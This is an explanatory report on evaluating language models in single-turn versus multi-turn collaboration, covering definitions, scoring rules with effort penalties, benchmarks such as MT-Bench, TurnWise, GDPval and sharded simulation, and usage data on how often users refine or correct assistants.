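# Evaluating language models in single-turn and multi-turn collaboration: negotiation, iterative refinement and changing user goals

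## What single-turn and multi-turn evaluation measure

A large language model is a program trained on text to continue text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that answer users' messages, and many can also search the web, run code or make a booking. Researchers evaluate these models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Most evaluations are single-turn, meaning that the model receives one complete request and gives one answer to be scored. In real work, though, people often start with half a request, add details as they remember them, send a draft back, argue about terms, and occasionally decide that they want something else. Multi-turn evaluation is meant to measure how well a model works under those conditions.

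A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. The *conversation history* is everything the two have written so far, and the model uses it to write each new reply. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats a single-turn exchange as a conversation that ends after its first turn. It counts a conversation as multi-turn only if what the model does in one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones, so a series of separate questions on the same topic does not qualify.

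A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different models can be given the same test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean the set of tasks. According to a footnote in the guide, others call this a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. The sections below follow the footnote's usage because it is more convenient.

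Most scores come from one of two kinds of automatic grader. A *verifier* is a mechanical check, such as running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known result. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's answer, usually against written criteria. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes verifiers as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to reject good answers that take an unexpected form. In its example, a simulated flight booking, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, got the customer a better result, and failed the task as written. Judges can grade open-ended answers and tone, but their scores vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Li and colleagues report that in the study that made judges popular, strong models agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time.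 That is good enough for many comparisons but still allows many individual errors.

A multi-turn test also needs a user. This is often a *user simulator*, a program (usually another language model with instructions) that plays the user and may behave differently from real users.

### Turns and tool steps

An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Engineers also call each round of this loop a "turn", as Anthropic does when it describes agents as operating "over many turns". In this report, those rounds are *tool steps*, and a turn begins only when the user writes something.

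A single turn can contain a full day's work. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an OpenAI model looked after a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with access to a computer and a bank account. Its prompt was one sentence telling it to grow the business. It made 1,129 tool calls in response, all of which belong to one turn as the term is used here. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reported that Claude spent 11 days putting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form with limited human guidance. "Limited" doesn't specify how many user messages there were, and the length of the job is little indication of the number.

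Ordinary use looks more like a conversation than a day-long autonomous task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in the coding agent Claude Code, from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. A day-long task tests planning and persistence, but a model can do well at it without having to incorporate a correction from another party.

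### The running example

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, explain their terms with a restaurant search, and a slightly longer version of it can illustrate the whole subject. In four successive messages, a user asks an assistant for a restaurant in New York, adds that the guests are vegan, changes the area to Brooklyn, and asks the assistant to book a table.

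The second message is a *disclosure*, because it tells the assistant something that was already true, that the guests are vegan. The first message was an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out details the right answer depends on. The third message is a *revision*, which keeps the task but changes one of its details. The fourth is a *task switch* from finding a restaurant to booking one, and the area and diet carry over. Revisions and task switches are both *goal changes*, because what the user wants has changed. The *active intent* is the set of requirements still in force at a given point. By the end, it is a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn, so a Manhattan restaurant that would have been a good answer to the second message is now a wrong one.

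Because Brooklyn is part of New York, the third message could be either a disclosure or a revision. It is a disclosure if the user had Brooklyn in mind from the start, and a revision if the user first meant anywhere in the city. The wording is the same in both cases, so in a test only the designer, who knows what the user wanted earlier, can tell which it is.

When the assistant drafts an invitation to the guests and the user asks for a shorter one, then for a warmer opening, this is *iterative refinement*, in which one piece of work improves over several rounds of feedback. If the user knows when the guests' trains arrive and the assistant can see which tables are free, neither can set a time alone, and working one out together is *joint planning*. If the assistant then writes to the restaurant's manager to get a lower price for a party of twelve, it is *bargaining*, since the manager would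 rather have a higher one. People call both joint planning and bargaining negotiation, but sharing information openly helps everyone in joint planning, whereas a bargainer who reveals the most the user would pay will probably end up with that price.

### Three regimes

A *single-turn evaluation* combines the user's four messages into one request to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. The score measures whether the model can solve a problem when it has all the information from the start.

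In a *static multi-turn evaluation*, the designer writes all four messages beforehand and sends them in order, whatever the model replies. This tests whether the model can keep track of a request that arrives in pieces. In an *interactive evaluation*, the next user message depends on what the model just said or did. If the assistant first asks about diet, the user answers and reveals the vegan requirement immediately. Asking a good question can improve the result only in an interactive evaluation, because a scripted user will not answer it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines multi-turn evaluations as those that use successive queries instead of a single static prompt. This definition covers both scripted and responsive users, so readers cannot tell from the label "multi-turn" which kind a benchmark uses.

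Some tests are hard to classify. An evaluator might paste part of an old transcript into a prompt, such as the restaurant conversation up to the third message, and ask for the next reply. By the definitions above, this is a single-turn test even though the text is a dialogue, because the model answers once and never has to deal with an earlier answer of its own. Li and colleagues, however, count a test as static multi-turn evaluation if it has a fixed history and a target answer. The classification matters when comparing results because every model reads the same earlier replies in a pasted transcript, whereas in a live run each model carries its own mistakes forward.

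MT-Bench, an early and widely used multi-turn benchmark, has 80 dialogues in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Each dialogue has two fixed questions. The model's first answer stays in the history, so an early error can also affect the second answer. But the second question is the same regardless of the first answer, so Li and colleagues class the test as static.

Tack and colleagues' benchmark is harder to classify. They schedule the user's disclosures, revisions and task switches in advance, and the main version uses templates to turn each scheduled change into a sentence. In another version, a language model rephrases that sentence in light of the assistant's last reply. This changes only the wording, so a clarifying question cannot bring forward a detail scheduled for turn five. The rephrased version is technically interactive, but it is about as useful as a fixed script for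 measuring whether a model asks good questions.

### Hidden intent and the cost of effort

Most research on interactive evaluation uses the same formal setup. At turn t, the user has an intent, Iₜ, which is what they want. Their message, uₜ, expresses part of that intent. The model can't observe the intent directly, so it bases its reply, aₜ, on the history, hₜ, which contains uₜ and everything before it. The model's *policy*, written π(aₜ | hₜ), describes how it chooses replies. The user's next message, uₜ₊₁, depends on the history, the reply and the intent. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts repeatedly while observing only part of its situation.

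How much of a user's intent a message conveys depends on how the user writes it. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes each message as a lossy projection of the intent. Someone with one chance to ask tends to write a self-contained request, but in the middle of a conversation the same person may write "somewhere cheaper, like the other one" and expect to be understood. On this account, a model can fail in conversation at a task it is able to solve, because it has misunderstood which task the user wants done. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover cases where a model understands the request and still makes an error in the work.

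Accounts of multi-turn interaction differ in whether the user's intent can change. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), a paper on training assistants, treats the hidden intent as a single goal that stays fixed for the whole conversation, so everything the model learns about it remains true. Tack and colleagues let the intent change from turn to turn, so the model has to work out which of the things it has learned are still true.

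What remains is to say what counts as doing well. The *return* of a conversation is its overall score, and a simple form of it is

R = S − c × E

where S is success at the task, from 0 to 1, E is the effort the conversation cost the user, and c is the weight that the evaluator puts on effort. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, use a return of this kind to train an assistant. Their E is a weighted average of three quantities, each a share of some maximum: the number of user turns, the length of the user's messages and the length of the replies the user has to read. Drafts that the assistant writes and discards in private cost nothing. They set c at 0.01, so even the most laborious conversation loses only a hundredth of a point, and effort does little more than break ties between conversations that went equally well.

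*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores clarification more strictly. The model earns one point if it ends up with the right reading of an ambiguous request. Every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) it writes lowers the score, as do faults such as asking questions that are irrelevant to the ambiguity or come after it has been resolved. The user's typing does not affect the score. The two groups both subtract a penalty for interaction, but they define it somewhat differently.

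An invented example shows how much evaluation results depend on the scoring rule. A user asks for a restaurant in New York without mentioning diet. Of every 100 users who send this message, 60 need a conventional restaurant and 40 a vegan one, and no restaurant suits both groups. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0. The first message carries no penalty, but answering a clarifying question subtracts 0.1.

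| What the assistant does | Single-turn test | Interactive test |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a conventional restaurant, and the conversation ends | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Asks about diet, then recommends | 0 | 0.90 |
| Recommends first; an unhappy user corrects it, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Recommends first; an unhappy user corrects it, at a cost of 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The single-turn test scores the question zero because it doesn't recommend a restaurant. In the interactive test, asking the question scores 0.3 higher than guessing immediately. Ta and colleagues would call that gap the *regret* of guessing, meaning the value a policy loses against a reference strategy, if asking were the reference. The advantage of asking depends on how many users want each kind of restaurant. If 95 of the 100 users wanted a conventional restaurant, guessing would score 0.95 and asking would waste a little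 time.

The last two rows show that asking first is not always best. If a wrong suggestion is easy to correct, the assistant does best to suggest something and see how the user reacts. In that case 60 users lose nothing and 40 lose 0.1, so the average score is 0.96. Asking first is better once a correction lowers the score by more than 0.25. Correcting a name on a shortlist probably falls below that threshold. Correcting a table booking made with a deposit is probably well above it, as is correcting a long draft that the user must read before noticing what is wrong, which is the burden that Zeng and colleagues set out to reduce.

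The example also assumes that the assistant asks the right question and gets a usable answer. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged their model to ask more clarifying questions, its task scores fell in mathematics, coding and writing, even though their return included almost no penalty for asking.

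## Why most evaluations use one complete request

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely cited ranking that combines several benchmarks into one score per model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components for version 5.0.1, in use in November 2026. They cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and none of them has a user who replies. In GDP.pdf, the model reads a long professional document and answers in a single turn. AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks, but the agent's instructions state that it cannot interact with the user and should note its assumptions in a closing summary. The agent may take up to 500 "turns" on a task, but these are what this report calls tool steps. The turns in AutomationBench-AA are also tool steps, although Artificial Analysis calls its environment multi-turn.

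Until September 2026, the index included a test with a simulated user. One component was τ²-Bench Telecom, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it in June with a harder banking version, as part of a shift toward agents' work. In September, it replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a broader range of business software but has no simulated customer, so a model can now rank first without having to respond to a user's reply.

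One index can't establish what most evaluations look like, but SWE-bench, a standard coding benchmark, has the same design. It gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project, and *RealSWE* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a single problem statement with no further interaction. *RealSWE* compares such statements with what developers write to coding agents. It uses only the first message from each of 5,851 recorded sessions because SWE-bench has no equivalent of the later messages.

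MT-Bench, the two-question test described earlier, was an exception when it appeared in 2023, but it is now mostly of historical interest. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as close to saturated, with models scoring too near the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

### The case for a single request

Evaluators have good reasons to prefer single-turn tests, which are a practical way to compare models. Every model can get the same input, which makes differences in scores easier to attribute to the models. If the request is complete, the designer can decide in advance what counts as correct and use a verifier to check the answers. A single exchange costs little to run, so evaluators can test many models several times each. They also don't have to decide how a user would behave, because the test ends with the model's answer. Evaluators need separate evidence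 to determine whether single-turn scores also predict how well a model works with a person.

In a conversation, the premise about identical input holds only for the first message. In the restaurant search, one model might ask about diet while another recommends a steakhouse, and a sensible user would answer them differently. If the user could plausibly react to each reply in three ways, a conversation of six turns has 3⁵ = 243 possible courses and one of twelve turns has 3¹¹ = 177,147, before counting any variation in what the model writes. No designer can prepare for all of these. A static test can give every model the same user messages only by ignoring the replies. In an interactive test, the user's messages depend on the replies, so two models may have quite different conversations.

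Verifiers are easier to carry over to multi-turn evaluation. A designer who knows what the simulated user wants can still check whether the assistant booked a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. If the user changes a requirement, the designer needs a record of the active intent at each turn, which takes more work but is feasible. Scoring what happened before the booking is harder. One assistant may get there in two messages and another only after five corrections, but a check of the booking gives both full marks. To separate them, the evaluator has to choose a weight for the user's effort, the c in the formula for the return, which a verifier cannot determine.

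Conversations also cost more to run, and the cost grows faster than the number of turns. If every turn adds L tokens to the history, a model that rereads the whole history each time processes L + 2L + … + TL = L × T(T + 1)/2 tokens over T turns, or 36L for eight turns. Providers can reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed, but a user simulator also has to read the conversation. Real users are even more expensive. Graf and colleagues cite the cost of collecting conversations from people by hand. When they needed training data, they had a model write the user messages separately to avoid running a simulator.

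The last premise, that there is no user to model, is only partly true, because a complete request assumes a user who knows everything they want, writes it all down and never follows up. This user is easy to simulate, which is an advantage. Simulated users who reply can lose track of the dialogue or drift from their assigned goal, and a low score may then result from the simulator's errors.

### Comparing a model with itself

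Graf and colleagues partly tested whether single-turn scores predict performance in conversation. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a single-turn benchmark of general requests, and added a conversation before each one. Each resulting dialogue has up to eight user turns. The last is the original instruction, and a language model wrote the others as related questions. In one example, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sports, gets an answer, and then asks the assistant to describe the final seconds of a championship game as a commentator would. The last request makes sense on its own, so the evaluator can compare a model's answers with and without the earlier conversation.

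An old version of GPT-4 wrote all the earlier assistant replies, so every model under test reads the same text. GPT-4.1 judges the answers in pairs. The first comparison is between the tested model's answer in conversation and GPT-4's answer to the bare instruction, which gives a score comparable to an ordinary AlpacaEval score. The second is between the tested model's answer in conversation and its own answer to the bare instruction. In this second comparison, a score of 50% would mean that the conversation made no difference on average, and a lower score would mean that the judge tended to prefer the answer given without the conversation.

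| Model | Single-turn score (%) | Score in conversation (%) | Wins against its own single-turn answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
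| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |

Nine of the ten models fell below 50% against themselves. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, one of the smaller models. Graf and colleagues conclude that conversational ability is a separate dimension that single-turn tests don't measure.

The first two columns, however, put the models in almost the same order. Only two pairs of neighbors change places, and the rank correlation is 0.98 (1 would be identical order). Someone choosing a model for this kind of conversation could therefore rely on the single-turn ranking with little error. But the ranking doesn't show how much each model loses. GPT-5 Chat comes first in both columns, yet the judge preferred its single-turn answer about 60% of the time. The rank correlation between the single-turn score and the last column is only about 0.4, which is weak evidence of any relationship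 with ten models.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. A win rate counts how often the judge preferred an answer, and many of those preferences may have been slight. Graf and colleagues corrected for answer length when they compared models with GPT-4, but they report plain win rates for comparing a model with itself. Judges often favor longer answers, so if models write less late in a conversation, shorter answers could explain some of the apparent loss. The results also come from single runs. To check whether GPT-4's earlier replies affected the results, Graf and colleagues replaced them with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found similar scores and the same conclusions, but they report this check only for versions of Olmo 3 7B.

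Their training experiments gave mixed evidence for a separate ability. They continued training an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations, and its win rate against itself rose from 30.1% to 41.9%. When they cut every training conversation down to a single turn, the win rate still reached 40.2%, so most of this improvement came from additional chat data, whether or not it had several turns. Keeping the full conversations mattered more for the gap between the model's single-turn score and its score in conversation, which shrank from 13.9 points to 8.6 with the shortened data and to 4.9 with the full conversations.

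TurnWise covers a narrow part of conversation. Even its "multi-turn" half is, by the definitions above, a single-turn test with a transcript included in the prompt. The user never adds a requirement, corrects an answer or changes the goal. The test measures whether earlier related conversation makes the final answer worse, which is probably one of the milder difficulties a conversation can present. Laban and colleagues measured an average performance drop of 39% when the request was split across turns, and rankings of coding agents have changed when evaluators added rounds of user feedback. The near-perfect agreement between rankings in TurnWise may therefore not hold for harder kinds of collaboration.

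### Realistic work in one shot

A single-turn test can be realistic in most other respects. For OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks, each with a request, often reference files, and a finished product such as a legal document or a slide deck. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and a typical task takes them about seven hours. Other experts compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks in the public set, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human product in 47.6% of comparisons.

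Each model produced three answers to every task, and three experts graded each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automatic grader but don't consider it a full substitute for the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. For this kind of work, the cost of a test depends heavily on who grades it, and a single-turn design saves less than it would for a multiple-choice exam.

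Patwardhan and colleagues list as a limitation that their tasks are "precisely-specified and one-shot, not interactive". The prompt supplies the full context, whereas at work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. To measure how much this matters, they wrote shorter prompts, on average 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with these prompts and struggled to work out the missing context.

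That experiment shows that GPT-5 depended on a good brief, but it doesn't show how the model would do with a bad brief and a client who answers questions. A professional who didn't know which spreadsheet to use would probably ask the client, but GPT-5 couldn't ask and had to guess.

The one-shot design also limits the estimate of how much time a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average time for an expert to do a task at 404 minutes, and the time to review a model's attempt at 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and beat the human product 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and does the work alone whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

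4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the expert keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the expected time is 113.5 / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast.

The second calculation gives every attempt the same 39% chance of success. It assumes that the expert spends almost two hours finding out what is wrong with a draft, then asks for a new one without mentioning the problems. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that this understates how much the model helps, since a real professional would adjust the prompt. Suppose that the expert's comments raised the second attempt's chance of success to 60%, an invented figure. If the expert allowed two attempts before taking over, the task would then take about 281 minutes on average, compared with 333 minutes if the comments made no difference. GDPval can supply the 39% figure, but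 estimating the success rate after comments requires a test with a second turn.

### How often people come back

How much these omissions matter depends on how people use assistants. Anthropic (2026) studied 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai for its *AI Fluency Index* and found that in 85.7% of them users built on earlier exchanges to refine their work. Anthropic had screened the sample for substantive conversations with several exchanges, so the figure covers only users who had sent at least one follow-up message. The share among all conversations must be lower, but the index doesn't estimate it.

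*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) used a better sample for this purpose, 249,834 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai in April and May 2026. The paper defines *friction* as anything in the conversation that slows the user's progress, including vague requests, wrong answers and rounds of clarification, and reports it in 49.7% of conversations. In 38.6% of those cases the source was the model, for instance because it lacked a capability or made something up. In 18.8% the user had left out necessary details. In the largest group, 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misread the request.

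Missing details therefore played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly 30% of all conversations. A benchmark that always supplies a complete request excludes both this source of friction and users' efforts to recover from it. Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction, most often by correcting the model or supplying what was missing. Such repairs led to clarification, refinement or learning 61.8% of the time. Merely rewording the request worked less well. Conversations were also longer when more was at stake, from 6.5 turns for private, easily reversible tasks to 12.4 for those where a mistake could have severe legal, financial or public consequences.

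These percentages are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and the researchers never saw the conversations. They developed each labeling question on ten public chats. The model agreed with the human labels 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the questions until it agreed on all the examples. Because the same examples guided the revisions, this agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on new conversations. Anthropic, which ran the analysis for the Stanford group and two others, reports that some questions worked well on the public chats but produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. The definition of friction is also broad, so a helpful clarifying question could count as friction if it delayed the answer.

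*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found even more correction in sessions with coding agents, which the Stanford sample leaves out. Its dataset has almost 18,000 sessions, averaging about 13 user messages each, from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of turns. They pushed back by rejecting the work, reporting that it failed, redirecting the agent or supplying information it lacked. The agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns. Yet a language model rated most of the sessions largely successful, so objections seem to be an ordinary part of coding with an agent and not just a sign of a failing session.

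Few of these developers changed their minds about the goal. Baumann and colleagues labeled the user a "mind changer" in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The label describes a user's overall pattern in a session, so it probably misses many small revisions. The dataset is also limited to early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Some failed sessions are missing because the tool publishes logs only when the developer commits code.

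Other coding sessions are shorter, but they still typically have more turns than a single-turn benchmark allows. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and reports that a typical session has about four turns, with the agent taking around ten actions per user message. SWE-chat's average of 13 messages may be higher because of a minority of very long sessions and a different group of users.

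### When one request is enough

The same data offer some support for single-turn testing. The classifier detected no friction in about half of the Claude.ai conversations, and in 41% the user asked for the entire result at once. For some kinds of work, most of the user's contribution is in the first message. Shao and colleagues found that the AI worked with little or no human input in 58.7% of conversations about making presentation decks and 53.3% of those about converting documents, compared with 4.9% for personal medical guidance. GDPval's slide decks and documents are therefore closer to real use than its one-shot format might suggest, at least where the user has prepared a good brief.

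Many people do delegate a whole task in one message, but the message is often much vaguer than a benchmark prompt. In the Stanford data, the most common rating of how specifically users wrote was 2 on a six-point scale, which stands for a general direction that lacks precision. Even a single-turn test would represent these users better if its requests were short and incomplete, but it would need a rule for scoring a model that asks a question.

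Single-turn tests also help diagnose failures. When a model fails after six messages, the evaluator can't tell from the transcript alone whether it lost track of the conversation or could never have done the task. Giving it the same task as one complete request helps to separate these explanations. TurnWise relies on this kind of comparison. The multi-turn answers of GPT-5 Chat and Llama 3.1 8B both won 40.2% of the time against the same model's single-turn answers, although GPT-5 Chat is among the strongest models in the test and Llama 3.1 8B is the weakest.

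## When a fixed request is revealed piece by piece

In the simplest kind of multi-turn collaboration, the user's goal stays the same and each message after the first only reveals more of it. Once the assistant has read all the messages, it has the same information as if they had arrived together, so it should do equally well. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that it usually doesn't. The paper first appeared in May 2025, but the figures here come from the version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

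### Splitting an instruction into shards

Laban and colleagues' method, *sharded simulation*, starts from existing single-turn benchmarks, so every task comes with a way to check the answer. A language model splits each instruction into segments that each hold one piece of information, and the researchers drop any instruction that yields fewer than three. The model then rewrites each segment as a *shard*, a message that a person might type. The first shard always states the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order.

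In one example, the original problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Separate messages then add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message doesn't contain enough information to work out the answer, which is five hours.

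Rewriting could lose information, so each instruction has to pass a test. A model attempts three versions ten times each: the original, the shards joined into one message, and the joined shards in shuffled order. The instruction stays in the set only if both joined versions score at least 80% as well as the original. Two of the researchers then review every remaining instruction by hand. The manual work takes about three hours per 100 instructions.

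The six tasks have 90 to 120 instructions each. Four are pass/fail: writing a Python function (Code), turning a question into a database query (Database), producing the right calls to software tools (Actions) and solving grade-school word problems (Math). The other two are scored from 0 to 100. In Data-to-text, the model writes a caption for a table and is scored on word overlap with human captions. In Summary, it summarizes about 20 documents with citations, and an LLM judge grades the result.

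### How the simulated conversation runs

For the pass/fail tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It sees all the shards and the conversation so far, and in each message it reveals at most one shard, reworded to fit. If the assistant asks about a detail, the simulator answers with the shard that covers it, so a good question can change the order in which shards are revealed. The assistant is not told that the request is incomplete. After each reply, another model call checks whether the reply contains an attempted answer and, if so, extracts it for the verifier. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no shards remain.

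A conversation's score is the score of its best attempt. An assistant that receives the instruction in six shards can make six attempts, while one that receives the complete instruction gets one. This scoring rule favors the sharded condition, so it can't explain a lower score in that condition. Simulator errors can't explain much of it either, since Laban and colleagues inspected conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid.

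They compared five conditions:

- *Full*: the original instruction in one message.
- *Concatenated*: all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- *Sharded*: one shard at a time, as described above.
- *Recap*: a sharded conversation followed by one more message, which tells the assistant that its answers were wrong, lists every shard and asks it to try again.
- *Snowball*: a sharded conversation in which each message also repeats all the earlier shards.

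Rewording the instruction accounts for the performance lost between the full and concatenated conditions, and spreading it over several turns accounts for the loss between concatenated and sharded.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same conversation can go well once and badly the next time. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and condition. From the scores S₁, …, S_N they computed three numbers:

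P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

P is average performance. A is *aptitude*, roughly how well the model performs on a good run, and U is *unreliability*, the difference in performance between a good run and a bad one.

Suppose ten runs of one instruction, given in full, score 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100 and 100. The average is 90. Aptitude, the 90th percentile, is 100, and unreliability, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, is 100 − 80 = 20. Ten sharded runs of the same instruction score 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. Now the average is 60, aptitude is 90 and unreliability is 90 − 20 = 70. The average has fallen by a third, and most of that loss comes from the bad runs, since the good runs are almost as good as before.

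The measures behave differently on pass/fail tasks, where every score is 0 or 100. A model that solves an instruction in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If it solved the same instruction in all ten runs when given the full text, its aptitude there would also be 100, so the drop to six successes doesn't register as a loss of aptitude. High aptitude on these tasks means only that the model sometimes succeeds. The measures still show whether failures are concentrated in a few instructions or spread across all of them. A model that always solves six instructions out of ten and never solves the other four has the same average as one that solves each of the ten about 60% of the time, but the first model's unreliability is 0 and the second's is 100.

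### What the 2025 models did

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in shards, and the average drop from full to sharded was 39%. This is a relative figure, so a typical model kept about 61% of its original score. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, was close to the average:

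| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Actions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Data-to-text | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summary | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models, concatenated scores averaged 95.1% of full scores, so rewording explains little of the loss. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. GPT-4.1 kept 61.8% of its full score, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, lost about as much: OpenAI's o3 kept 64.1% and DeepSeek-R1 kept 60.8%.

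Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. Part of this contrast comes from how the measures work, since four of the six tasks are pass/fail. But it still shows that most failures were not consistent, meaning that the same model often succeeded on another run with the same shards. Starting again is therefore a sensible response when a conversation has gone wrong, and Laban and colleagues recommend it, preferably with all the requirements in one message.

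Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, didn't solve the problem. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, it was still 29.7 points with both the assistant and the simulated user at zero. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

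Real users may not split a request this finely, so Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into larger pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there are at least two. That fits GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability shows no steady trend beyond three pieces, better than it fits GPT-4o.

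The effect also depends on the task. When GPT-4o translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, it scored no lower than when it received the whole document at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated more or less separately, whereas a new condition on a database query can change the entire query. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses when the model has to produce something, the request has several requirements, and each new requirement affects the whole answer.

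### Early answers

Their main explanation is that models answer too soon. With half the facts missing, a model fills the gaps with guesses, writes a complete solution, and then keeps building on it as the user supplies the real facts. In one conversation, the user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model invents four kinds of pastry, including a chocolate croissant, and keeps adjusting their calories as the user describes the cinnamon rolls and blueberry muffins that Andrew actually made. After the last fact, it reports 45,000 calories, which covers only the muffins and leaves out another 40,000 from the rolls.

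The logs contain several signs of this pattern. In Code and Math, the two tasks where the timing of the first attempt varied considerably, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Answers also grew longer as conversations went on. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 when the model received the full instruction at once. In Summary, where new documents arrived at every turn, the final summaries drew 20% of their citations from the last turn's documents but only 8% each from those of the second and third turns.

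The timing result is a correlation, and models may wait longer to answer when the instructions are easier to get right. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the explanation more directly. They reran the benchmark with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and again found losses that varied by model and task. In the finished conversations, they then replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the same model write the final answer again. If early wrong answers were the main problem, erasing them should have restored most of the lost performance.

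The replacement raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 2,973 conversations. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of the original reply, so the shorter history does not explain the gain. The replacement may also have removed useful context, such as a question the user had answered with "yes". Even so, such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that bad early answers cause most of the loss in performance.

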